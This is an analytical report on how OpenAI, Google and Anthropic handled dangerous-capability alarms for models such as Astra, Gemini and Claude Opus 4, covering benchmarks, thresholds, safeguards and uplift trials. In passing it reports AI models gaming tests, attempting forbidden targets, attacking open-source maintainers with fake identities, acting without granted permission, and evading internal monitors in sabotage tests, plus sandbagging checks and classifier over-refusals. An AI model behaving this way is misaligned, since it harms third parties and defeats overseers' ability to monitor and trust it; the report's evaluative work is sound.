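OpenAI handled contamination differently with SWE-bench Verified, the set of bug-fixing tasks in which CAISI also looked for cheating. In February 2026 it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and encouraged other developers to do the same. OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory, and that many of the tasks models kept failing had tests that rejected correct solutions. Scores could therefore be too high or too low, and nobody could remove the tasks and their solutions from the internet.

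Dropping SWE-bench Verified was sensible because it mainly served to compare models' coding ability, and nobody was relying on it to decide whether a model was too dangerous to release. The main loss was a long-running series of scores. But if OpenAI had dropped ExploitBench in August and done nothing else, it would have lost the evidence for an alarm without resolving the alarm. A developer with an unresolved alarm needs a result from a better test before it retires the old one.

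The Astra system card describes several retirements of this kind. OpenAI dropped two older hacking tests because models had begun to score close to the maximum, and replaced them with the harder ones described above. It also retired a biology test that asks which of five designed proteins will bind to a target, because some interim versions of the model had inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that there was only one right answer. OpenAI reported results for this test one last time (Astra scored 0%), explained the fault, and introduced new tests based on unpublished laboratory data.

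### What the hold cost

OpenAI stopped several things that summer, only some in response to the Astra alarm. After the Hugging Face incident, in which Astra played no part, it paused some frontier training for two weeks to make its systems more secure. Some of that training was for Astra, so the pause is easy to confuse with the hold that began on 7 August. The table is based on OpenAI's account of 1 September and the system card.

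| What OpenAI held back | Main reason | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Some frontier training, including some for Astra | Hugging Face incident | Two weeks |
| Large training runs for future versions of Astra | Higher security standards for training | Longer, with the main run restarting on 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Higher security standards for training | Still on hold on 1 September |
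| Internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls | Astra alarm | Until the work complied |
| Release of Astra | Astra alarm | At most 27 days |

The 27 days between the notice and the release are an upper limit on the delay, assuming that OpenAI would not have released Astra before 7 August anyway. Some of that time would have gone on ordinary testing. It is harder to tell how much the alarm delayed the large training runs. OpenAI describes that delay as a continuation of the pause after the incident, but the alarm must have made it more cautious about training even stronger versions of Astra.

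Attributing both pauses to the alarm would make future holds look more harmful than they are. Adding the two-week pause to the 27 days gives 41 days, about 50% more. In the earlier invented example, a needless pause did 10 units of harm and the cutoff for pausing was 17%. Increasing the harm by half, to 15 units, raises the cutoff to 23%, so a developer that made this mistake would ignore some alarms it should act on.

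The hold also disrupted less work than a full stop would have. OpenAI paused only the work that didn't meet its controls, so each team could resume once it met them. Some of the slowdown had already begun. Axios reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier the same week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". If the alarm had been false, OpenAI would have lost some weeks of sales and research, and defenders would have waited longer for a useful tool. But OpenAI would have kept the encryption and monitoring, which it would soon have needed for another model.

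A longer hold would raise a different objection. When Anthropic loosened its own policy in February, it argued that a developer that pauses alone may leave the world less safe if less careful competitors carry on. Four weeks of partial delay is too short to test that argument, but a six-month hold while rivals released similar models would be a much harder decision.

### Restrictions at release

OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and planned to give it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. The main restrictions therefore limited what the model would do for users rather than who could use it. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a smaller group, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

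The standard version of Astra would review code for security problems and help fix them, but it would refuse to write a demonstration attack, which security staff use to prove that a flaw is real. It completed 2.4% of such requests in OpenAI's tests, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders. Only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work at first, and OpenAI planned to expand access in the following weeks.

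OpenAI also extended its internal monitoring to most outside use. Another AI system reads Astra's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task that looks unauthorised. OpenAI expected this to interrupt some legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. Some of the disruption from the alarm therefore fell on customers and continued after the hold had ended.

### Who judged that the risk was low enough

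OpenAI chose the 20 flaws, ran the test and interpreted the result. This would have been a serious problem if the test had cleared Astra, because OpenAI was waiting to release the model. But the test supported a finding that brought the company more obligations, so self-interest is a less likely explanation for the result, although a reputation for unmatched hacking skill can also help sell a model to defenders. Outsiders could assemble a similar set of flaws from the same public disclosures, and Irregular and the AI Security Institute reached broadly similar conclusions about Astra's skill with their own tests.

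The decision to release deserves more suspicion. The framework required the safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership decided that they did, and needed no outside body to agree. It relied on an internal report, and the public has only a summary of it.

There was evidence in favour of the safeguards. Without the surrounding filters, Astra refused 91.5% of test prompts designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for Sol. Four private companies tried to defeat the full set of safeguards and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

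The evidence on Astra's own conduct is less reassuring. OpenAI tested models in an imitation of the Hugging Face situation, giving them very hard or impossible tasks and a tempting way to cheat. Sol went for the forbidden target in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how this test relates to Astra's training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. If a model's training covered situations like those in a test, contamination can make it look safer as well as more capable.

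Other testers saw worse behaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes independent tests that appear in the system card but not in the launch announcement. In these simulations, Astra attacked volunteers who maintain widely used software, created fake identities, and sometimes asked for permission and went ahead without it. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a finding from 28 September that Astra behaved this way more often than earlier OpenAI models. The simulations put no real people at risk, but the results are hard to reconcile with a score of zero on OpenAI's own test.

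Monitoring, one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on for Astra, its first Critical model, is supposed to catch such behaviour when training fails to prevent it. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, the model before it. When testers told Astra to evade the company's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI may still have been right that the remaining risk was acceptable, especially with the strongest abilities restricted.

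## Gemini: alarms investigated and stood down

In 2025, tests of Google's Gemini models set off two alarms, one about hacking and one about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google investigated both and, unlike in the Astra case, concluded that no model had reached the dangerous level. It kept its extra safeguards anyway. The hacking alarm stayed on for later models. The next major model was below the CBRN alert threshold, but by then Google had redefined the dangerous level.

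### An alert comes before the level

Google tests its models at intervals, so a model built between two rounds of testing could reach a Critical Capability Level before anyone noticed. Google therefore sets its alert thresholds somewhat below these levels, leaving a gap that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) calls a "safety buffer". If a model stays below the alert threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the level. Google also runs extra tests when a model's abilities jump.

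An alert is therefore partly a warning about the next model. It starts a second stage, in which Google assesses how close the current model is to the capability level, consulting outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan. Under Google's February 2025 framework, the plan could include pausing release or further development if the available safeguards were not good enough.

The second stage has its own margin, for measurement error. Under the rule-out standard described in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), if Google cannot rule out that a model has reached a level, it labels the model accordingly and applies safeguards. Suppose a level sits at 80 on some scale, the alert is at 60, and Google's measurements could be off by 10. A model that scores 65 triggers the alert, but its true score is at most 75, so Google can rule out the level. A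 model that scores 72 might really be at 82, so Google cannot rule it out.

Google added two Tracked Capability Levels in April 2026. One covers help with CBRN attacks, and the other covers models that are stealthy and aware enough of their situation that Google can't rule out that they could undermine human control. Google assesses the remaining risk from a model at a Tracked level, but only a Critical level also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards make the risk acceptable. Alert thresholds apply only to Critical levels, and hacking has no Tracked level.

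The Tracked level for stealth has almost the same wording as an earlier Critical level. The change is not necessarily a demotion, because the earlier level was exploratory and the new one adds explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

### The cyber alarm

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to reach the alert threshold for hacking. Google had released it without a published safety report, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) in April that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The relevant level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, then described a model that could cut the cost of a high-impact attack at least tenfold. *Uplift* is the advantage a model gives an attacker over someone without it.

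Google's main test was a set of capture-the-flag challenges covering reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Twelve were "hard", meaning at the level of an experienced professional.

| Model | Hard challenges solved | Alert threshold | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (spring 2025) | Not comparable, as Google later made some challenges harder | Reached | Not reached |
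| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | 4 of 12 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 11 of 12 | Reached | Not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Not published | Reached | Not reached |

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) gives the figure for Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. In November, Google reported a score of 6 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 models, without explaining the difference.

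In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached any Tracked or Critical level. Gemini 4 Argon followed in the autumn and went first to cybersecurity defenders, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a trusted-access programme called Fairwind and includes a separate assessment against the Critical level for hacking. Gemini 4 Carbon also went to defenders first, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*.

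Google's framework allows small releases to trusted users even without a full capability assessment, if Google judges the remaining risk acceptable. Releasing a model to defenders first therefore does not mean Google has determined that the model has reached the Critical level.

### Eleven of twelve, then none of thirteen

In two of its 11 successes, Gemini 3 Pro found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the model could probably have solved both challenges as intended, and that the shortcuts had made them only slightly easier. Google took the cautious option and counted both. Without them, the score would have been 9 of 12, still well above the earlier models.

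The comparison with earlier models is less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro could take more steps than its predecessors and had extra tools, including a custom web search. Google does not report a score with search switched off, so it is unclear how much the model relied on it. As in OpenAI's tests of deep research, a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge, more than some earlier models. But extra attempts can't explain the whole improvement, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had 100.

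Google DeepMind acknowledges that the comparison isn't like for like and says its priority is to measure the newest model accurately. This is the right priority because a capability threshold concerns what a model can do, not how much it has improved.

The 12 older challenges each test a single difficult step, such as writing an attack for a known flaw. Google expected these to become too easy for models, so it had worked with the same outside company on 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. A model might have to survey a network, break into one machine, map what it can reach from there, and break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google concluded that the model was above the alert threshold but below the Critical level. Outside testers also found that it did well on easier tasks and struggled with hard ones.

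If Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each new challenge, its 13 failures suggest that most of the challenges probably contained at least one step it could almost never complete. A model that gets through each stage of a four-stage attack half the time would complete the whole attack in about 6% of attempts, and would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 75.

The model could still have been good at the other steps, and a person who can do the missing step could use it for the rest. An end-to-end score would not show that help. Google DeepMind had similarly warned in August that its tests of autonomous hacking could not rule out significant help to humans.

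Under the old definition, this might not have mattered. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, divided equally among four stages, and a model does three of them for almost nothing. The cost falls to about $25,000, a fourfold reduction, which is well short of the required tenfold. If the model can't help with a stage that accounts for more than a tenth of the cost, it stays below the old level.

But Google judged Gemini 3 Pro under a new definition, which requires enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" and sets no fixed factor for cost reduction. If attacks cost a quarter as much, more people could attempt them. Testing whether the model can finish an attack alone doesn't measure the resulting harm. Google has a method for estimating that harm, for which it studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the past 15 years and asked experts what each phase had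 cost and how much of it AI could automate. It has not published the resulting estimate for Gemini 3 Pro.

Google called its results on the new challenges "preliminary" and did not say whether human experts had solved those challenges. Every model will fail a broken challenge, and Google did spot-check transcripts for such spurious failures. It also ran automated checks for sandbagging, but it reports reading transcripts by hand for signs of sandbagging only in its tests of AI research and misalignment, not hacking.

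Google's conclusion was probably right for November 2025, since a model that can't complete any of 13 realistic attacks is unlikely to transform the work of professional hackers. The stages that Gemini 3 Pro completed in each challenge would be better evidence than its score of zero out of 13.

### The CBRN alarm

The second alarm came from Deep Think in August 2025. Google asked 15 experts, eight of them its own, to work through attack scenarios with the model. The experts estimated how much the model would improve a motivated attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the attacker's chance without the model varied, but they judged that it helped substantially more than web search with some stages. Google declared the alert threshold reached mainly because of this judgment and the model's general capabilities. Deep Think also scored higher than earlier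 Gemini models on every multiple-choice test of relevant knowledge.

Google could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the Critical level and said it needed to study the matter further. Much as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4, it released the model anyway with additional safeguards, including filters against dangerous answers, automated review of usage with human follow-up, and bans for abusive accounts. An internal council reviewed the safety case before launch. Because the safeguards were ready, Google could release the model without first settling the question. Deep Think refused harmless requests more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google doesn't say how much of this came from the CBRN safeguards, so their effect on users is hard to judge.

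In November, Google DeepMind reported that "subsequent analysis confirmed" that Deep Think had not reached the level. The report does not describe the analysis or say which version of the definition Google applied.

The same report put Gemini 3 Pro below even the alert threshold, although it did significantly better than earlier models on a set of biology tests and no worse on a virology test. Google relied on other evidence. Experts who worked through attack scenarios with Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and that its answers lacked usable detail. Outside testers in chemistry and biology agreed, and found that people with less training got little help from it and were sometimes worse off. Google also considered preliminary results from a randomised trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices did laboratory work with or without AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google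 called the results "a useful signal" but gave no figures.

Google kept its safeguards for Gemini 3 Pro and its successor. In November, it had described Gemini 3 Pro's information as "occasionally actionable". By February, Google DeepMind described Gemini 3.1 Pro's information as "highly accurate and actionable" but still not complete enough at critical stages, and placed this model below the alert threshold too. In July, Helen King, Google DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, said that no model had yet reached a critical level and that Google would not launch a model at that level without appropriate safeguards, according to Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026).

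### Better calibration or a moved line

Google published the new definitions on 22 September 2025, seven weeks after the Deep Think alarm.

| | February 2025 | September 2025 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN: who gets help | Attackers with few resources | Attackers with few or moderate resources |
| CBRN: what help | Significant help with scientific procedures that have both peaceful and harmful uses | Uplift in Google's "reference scenarios" |
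| CBRN: result | A substantially greater ability to cause mass casualties | Additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Cyber: what help | Significant help with high-impact attacks | Sufficient uplift with high-impact attacks |
| Cyber: result | Costs fall at least tenfold, compared with using 2024 AI | Additional expected harm at severe scale |

The CBRN level became easier to reach in one respect, because it now also covers attackers with moderate resources. It probably became harder to reach in another, because the old definition was about what an attacker would be able to do, while expected harm also depends on how many people would try.

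Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 1% to 3%. Tripling the chance is arguably a substantial increase in ability, so the model might meet the old definition. Now suppose someone makes a serious attempt once every ten years and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. The model then adds 20 expected deaths a year (0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000). Google has not published the figure needed to judge whether that is "severe scale".

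According to Google DeepMind, the new approach assesses the harm a model might add in the real world instead of "primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". There is a good case for this change, because the February framework acknowledged that its levels were deliberately conservative and that their connection to real harm was unclear. Google DeepMind (2025) said in September that the revision drew on lessons from applying earlier versions.

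Google's conduct also fits this explanation. The cyber alert stayed on under the new framework, so if Google had rewritten the definitions to silence its alarms, it only partly succeeded. Google also kept the CBRN safeguards, so it gained little from being below the threshold. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the April 2026 revision raised the recommended security for models at these levels to cover insider threats and well-resourced non-state groups.

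The suspicion that Google changed the threshold is based on the timing and on how little outsiders can check. Outsiders can at least try to measure a tenfold cost reduction, though it is difficult, but they can't test a model against scenarios and an amount of harm that Google hasn't disclosed. Google withholds details of its CBRN threat models to prevent misuse, which is reasonable for the scenarios but doesn't explain why it also withholds the amount of harm.

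*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a study of eight release documents from four developers, raises the broader objection that the evidence that matters most to a decision can stay inside the company. In a July 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute (2025) rated Google's disclosure on CBRN tests as moderately detailed, while some developers had published no such tests. But those ratings concern test results, and the Gemini case depends on how Google interprets those results.

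Using expected harm also makes it easier to count a shortage of attackers twice. The shortage now affects whether a model reaches the level, and Google's current framework lets the company consider it again when deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient.

Better calibration is the more likely motive, mainly because the cyber alert still stood after the change. But a well-meant revision can still set the threshold in the wrong place, and Google has not published enough to rule that out.

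### What an outsider would need to see

The model, the definition and the evidence all changed between August and November. To separate their effects, Google would have to judge both models under both definitions.

| | Old definition and alert | New definition and alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep Think** | Alert reached, Critical level undecided in August | Not published |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | Not published | Below the alert |

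If Gemini 3 Pro was also below the old alert threshold, the alert must have cleared because of the model itself or better evidence about what it could do, not because of the new definition. If Gemini 3 Pro was above the old threshold and Deep Think is below the new one, the alert cleared because the threshold changed.

Google could still defend that second result by showing that the new line is better placed. It would need to publish how much expected harm counts as severe and the results of the laboratory trial. It could show the scenarios to an outside reviewer in confidence. Dated drafts of the definition would also help, because a draft written before the experts tested Deep Think could not have been a response to their findings. Ideally, the same experts would rate both models without knowing which was which, since a new panel may have higher standards.

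Google could publish the missing analysis without revealing how to make a weapon. Until it does, the stand-down is credible mainly because Google kept the safeguards in place. If Google ever removes them because of the November finding, it should publish the analysis first.

### An alert that stays on

The cyber alert stayed on from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the score on hard challenges rose from 4 to 11 out of 12. An alert that every new model triggers gives little evidence about any one of them. Suppose it flags every model over the Critical level but also 95% of those below it. If a model had a 10% chance of being over the level before the alert, the alert raises that chance only to 10.5%.

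The alert still means that Google's buffer has run out. Google can no longer assume that the next model will stay below the Critical level until the next test, and a negative result for one model doesn't show that the next one will also test negative. Google therefore has to check each new model against the Critical level itself, which is why it did extra cyber testing on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The alert is now more a standing condition than a warning, because it also keeps the safeguards in place.

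A standing condition is useful, but Google also needs a new warning between the old alert and the Critical level. Google's April 2026 framework allows the company to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from the Critical level. The equivalent passage in the February 2025 version suggested additional assessments instead. Raising an alert threshold because a model has crossed it is open to abuse, but a threshold that every model crosses is not much use. Google could keep reporting the old score and set a new alert threshold on the harder challenges before it tests the next model.

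The 13 whole-attack challenges are well suited to this, because a score of zero leaves room to measure progress. A first complete attack would be an obvious point to set a new alert. In November, Google said it hoped to publish more about these challenges. In February, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at hacking than Gemini 3 Pro, but gave no score on either set of challenges, so readers could not tell whether the model had completed its first attack.

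## Claude Opus 4: safeguards switched on without proof of the capability

In May 2025, a few months before Google's alarm over Deep Think, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without knowing whether it had reached a biological-weapons threshold. Anthropic applied the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which its policy required for models above the threshold. This was a *precautionary designation*, meaning the company treated a model as above a threshold without having established that it was.

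Later laboratory evidence suggests that models of that generation helped novices less than Anthropic had feared, though it doesn't settle the question. By the time it appeared, the burden of the safeguards had become so small that Anthropic had little reason of its own to seek an answer.

### The clauses behind the decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect eight days before the release. Under the policy, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. The baseline was what such people could do with funding, up to a year, and the online resources available in 2023.

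Under this rule-out standard, Anthropic could keep a model on the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards only by showing that the model was unlikely to reach the threshold, even if outsiders improved it with widely available techniques. The company also had to explain any low scores and check that they reflected the model's abilities and not faults in the tests. If it couldn't make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Anthropic warned in a footnote that this uncertainty could last for a substantial period.

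Applying the ASL-3 safeguards without proof that the model had the capability also meant carrying out a follow-up assessment to confirm that it was far enough below the next threshold, which concerned substantial help to a state weapons programme. Without the follow-up, a developer could apply one set of safeguards and never check whether the model needed stronger ones.

Anthropic ruled out the higher threshold using computer-based biology tasks and two days of conversations between the model and an outside expert, who found the model about as capable as its predecessor. Some of the task answers were in the published literature, but that could only have inflated the model's scores, so it doesn't weaken the case for ruling out the threshold.

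According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after its previous release, Claude Sonnet 3.7, to give its next top model the stronger ASL-3 safeguards whether or not it had established a need for them, so the test results did not prompt the decision. Anthropic wanted to have the safeguards running early and to learn from using them.

The clause required Anthropic to switch on the safeguards once it failed to rule out that the model had passed the threshold, although Anthropic described this in its announcement as caution that the policy allowed. This affects a stand-down because a company can drop a voluntary precaution whenever it likes, but not safeguards that a rule-out standard requires. Anthropic promised to keep evaluating Opus 4 and said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

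### Tests that disagreed

The most realistic test was a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group scored 63%, a ratio of 2.53. The ratio was 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time, and 1.53 for Sonnet 3.7.

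Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was therefore on the acceptable side, but Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The arithmetic supports this judgment. Both averages had a margin of 13 points. If that is a standard deviation and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly be from 1.8 to 3.6. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been 2.9.

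No model could have reached the upper cutoff, a ratio of 5, because the internet group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4. Anthropic's alternative cutoff, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, was also out of reach if this means a gain of 80 percentage points. The trial could therefore help clear a model but could hardly have shown that one was over the threshold.

The other tests gave a mixed picture.

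| Test | Anthropic's cutoff | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks, best of five attempts | Below 50% rules out the threshold, above 80% indicates it | 83% and 72% |
| Virology troubleshooting questions | The expert average of 22.1% | Above it, like the previous model |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | Better on 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | Never achieved both |

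Some of the disagreement came from the tests themselves. Earlier models had already beaten the experts at virology troubleshooting, so that test could no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a merely knowledgeable one. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk had also quickly become too easy. On the weapons questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic considered the human grading unreliable.

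The tests also covered different parts of the work. Opus 4 had improved at planning and using tools much more than at recalling facts about weapons. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned it for three days, found substantially more risk at some stages but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the planning trial, every participant's plan had a critical failure.

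A mistake in one step can ruin a weapons project, so uneven results like these don't prove that a model can guide a novice through the whole project. But they don't rule it out either, since an attacker might get past the step where the model is weak some other way.

Anthropic had to use judgment even in deciding that its two new models needed different safeguards. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the virology tasks, in the same inconclusive range as Opus 4's second result. Anthropic left it under ASL-2, mainly because it had been less helpful in the experts' assessment and in the planning trial. But the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one.

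### Novices in a real laboratory

A written plan is weak evidence that its author could carry it out. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory pilot in which access to Claude made no visible difference to participants' performance. The pilot had only eight participants, and both groups did surprisingly well on fairly basic tasks.

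Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, began a much larger trial in June 2025, a month after the release of Opus 4. Google considered this trial's preliminary results when it assessed Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic helped sponsor the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that had no authority over the design.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on tasks that model building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Active Site randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models, including Opus 4, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

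| Share completing the core tasks | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) |

The AI models appeared to help modestly. In the group with the models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the group without them. The group with the models also had a larger share of people reach each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

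Work at a computer produced a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of four tests. The models often did better by themselves, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Only 11% of participants used Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study, so the study is weak evidence about that model.

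Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations and found that bad advice contributed to the gap, as did chatbots' apparent inability to teach manual skill. One task required participants to choose the right DNA fragments before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) finished the task. But many had also requested wrong fragments and then used them. Only 29 began their last attempt with the right fragments and method, so the success rate for the manual part could have been as high as 41%.

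This makes the trial less reassuring about newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, add that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and warn against relying on inexperience as a defence.

### What the trial can say about the earlier alarm

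The laboratory trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make most novices several times more successful at this kind of work. Many specialists had expected a larger effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts.

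The Active Site study is weaker evidence about whether Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's threshold. Participants could switch between three companies' models, so the result doesn't isolate Opus 4's effect. They had 156 hours in the laboratory, whereas the threshold allows an attacker up to a year. But Active Site supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

So few people finished that the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues estimate that it had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of completing the core tasks, but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling. The model in the earlier invented example had a 33% chance of being over the threshold after one positive test. A negative trial would lower that chance to about 12% if a model over the threshold would triple the odds, but only to 25% if it would double them. Both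 figures assume that a model that gives no help would produce a negative trial 95% of the time.

Either figure is far above the 2% cutoff for safeguards in that example. The trial makes it more likely that Anthropic's alarm was false, but it doesn't make the safeguards a mistake. Anthropic also had to decide nine months before the results came out.

### What the precaution cost

The main new safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' requests and Claude's answers to block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. They sometimes block harmless requests, and running them takes extra computing power. When it activated ASL-3, Anthropic said only that it expected these errors to affect a narrow range of traffic and the extra computing to be "moderate".

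Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported that an earlier version of the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on ordinary traffic and required 23.7% more computing. A second Anthropic paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026), described an improved system in which a classifier that uses little computing screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. This system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic and needed one fortieth of the computing of a version that ran a large classifier on every exchange.

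That is a drop from about 3,800 additional refusals per million requests to about 500. The comparison is rough because the papers measured different systems on different traffic.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are most affected by mistaken refusals. Suppose 2% of requests concern biology research and all the mistaken refusals are among them. An overall rate of 0.38% would then block 19% of the biology requests, and even 0.05% would block 2.5%. A virologist might find the first version unusable, even though most customers would hardly notice the classifiers.

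Anthropic offered vetted organisations exemptions from some of the blocking. An organisation needed an established relationship with Anthropic, basic security and a record of following the company's rules. A university or drug company could probably meet these conditions, but an independent scientist or a new laboratory might not.

ASL-3 also required stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic added more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, and a rule that a second person must approve access to the weights. Security and related work took up 5.2% of its staff, near the bottom of the 5–10% that the policy expected. A new version of the policy, which took effect eight days before the release, was also easier to satisfy because it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

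Only some of these costs were due to the alarm, because a company with valuable models would need much of the security anyway, and the classifiers would be ready for later models. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that it had been able to implement ASL-3 "at reasonable costs", but it gave no total.

### Whether anyone still needs the answer

If needless safeguards do little enough harm, their developer may have little reason to find out whether they are necessary. If better classifiers cut that harm to a tenth, the cutoff in the earlier example falls from about 2% to 0.2%. Almost no affordable trial could lower the probability that far and so change the decision.

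Verification is also slow and expensive. A co-author of the Active Site trial puts its cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year (METR, 2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running. The co-author advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, since classifiers probably take months to develop and improve with use.

This case for acting first is convincing for a model like Opus 4, which Anthropic runs on its own systems. If a later trial reveals more danger than expected, the company can tighten the safeguards. It could not do so for a model whose weights anyone can download, and METR's post makes an exception for irreversible releases.

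The argument's weakness is that a precaution can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Anthropic's policy required the company to re-approve the safeguards at least once a year, but only to confirm that they were suitable and working. The policy set no date for deciding whether Opus 4 had needed them. Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, was not different enough to require another round of formal evaluations, although Anthropic ran some automated tests voluntarily. Anthropic kept the safeguards for the new model without having settled whether Opus 4 had needed them.

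When a precaution applies to every leading model, outsiders also can't tell from it whether a company has found a dangerous capability or merely failed to rule one out. Anthropic acknowledged this problem when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. Its models passed most of the quick tests, while laboratory results remained ambiguous and arrived after more powerful models had come out. The company had protected its own models, but its uncertainty made "a weak external case" for asking other developers and governments to act. A calculation limited to one company's safeguards misses this disadvantage of leaving the question open.

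Verifying the capability will also matter more at higher thresholds, where Anthropic expects that one company may be unable to implement some of the safeguards alone. A developer that can't switch on those safeguards as a precaution may have to either halt or accept the risk, so it would need to know whether the model has the capability.

METR's post proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year, each with several models, to check the quicker tests that developers run before every release. This is a better use for such trials than trying to clear a model that will be out of date by the time they finish. Opus 4 multiplied people's scores by 2.5 on written plans, while a mix of models from the same period multiplied success by perhaps 1.4 in the laboratory. The two figures measure different things, but developers could learn from repeated comparisons how far to trust a planning score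 when the next alarm depends on one.

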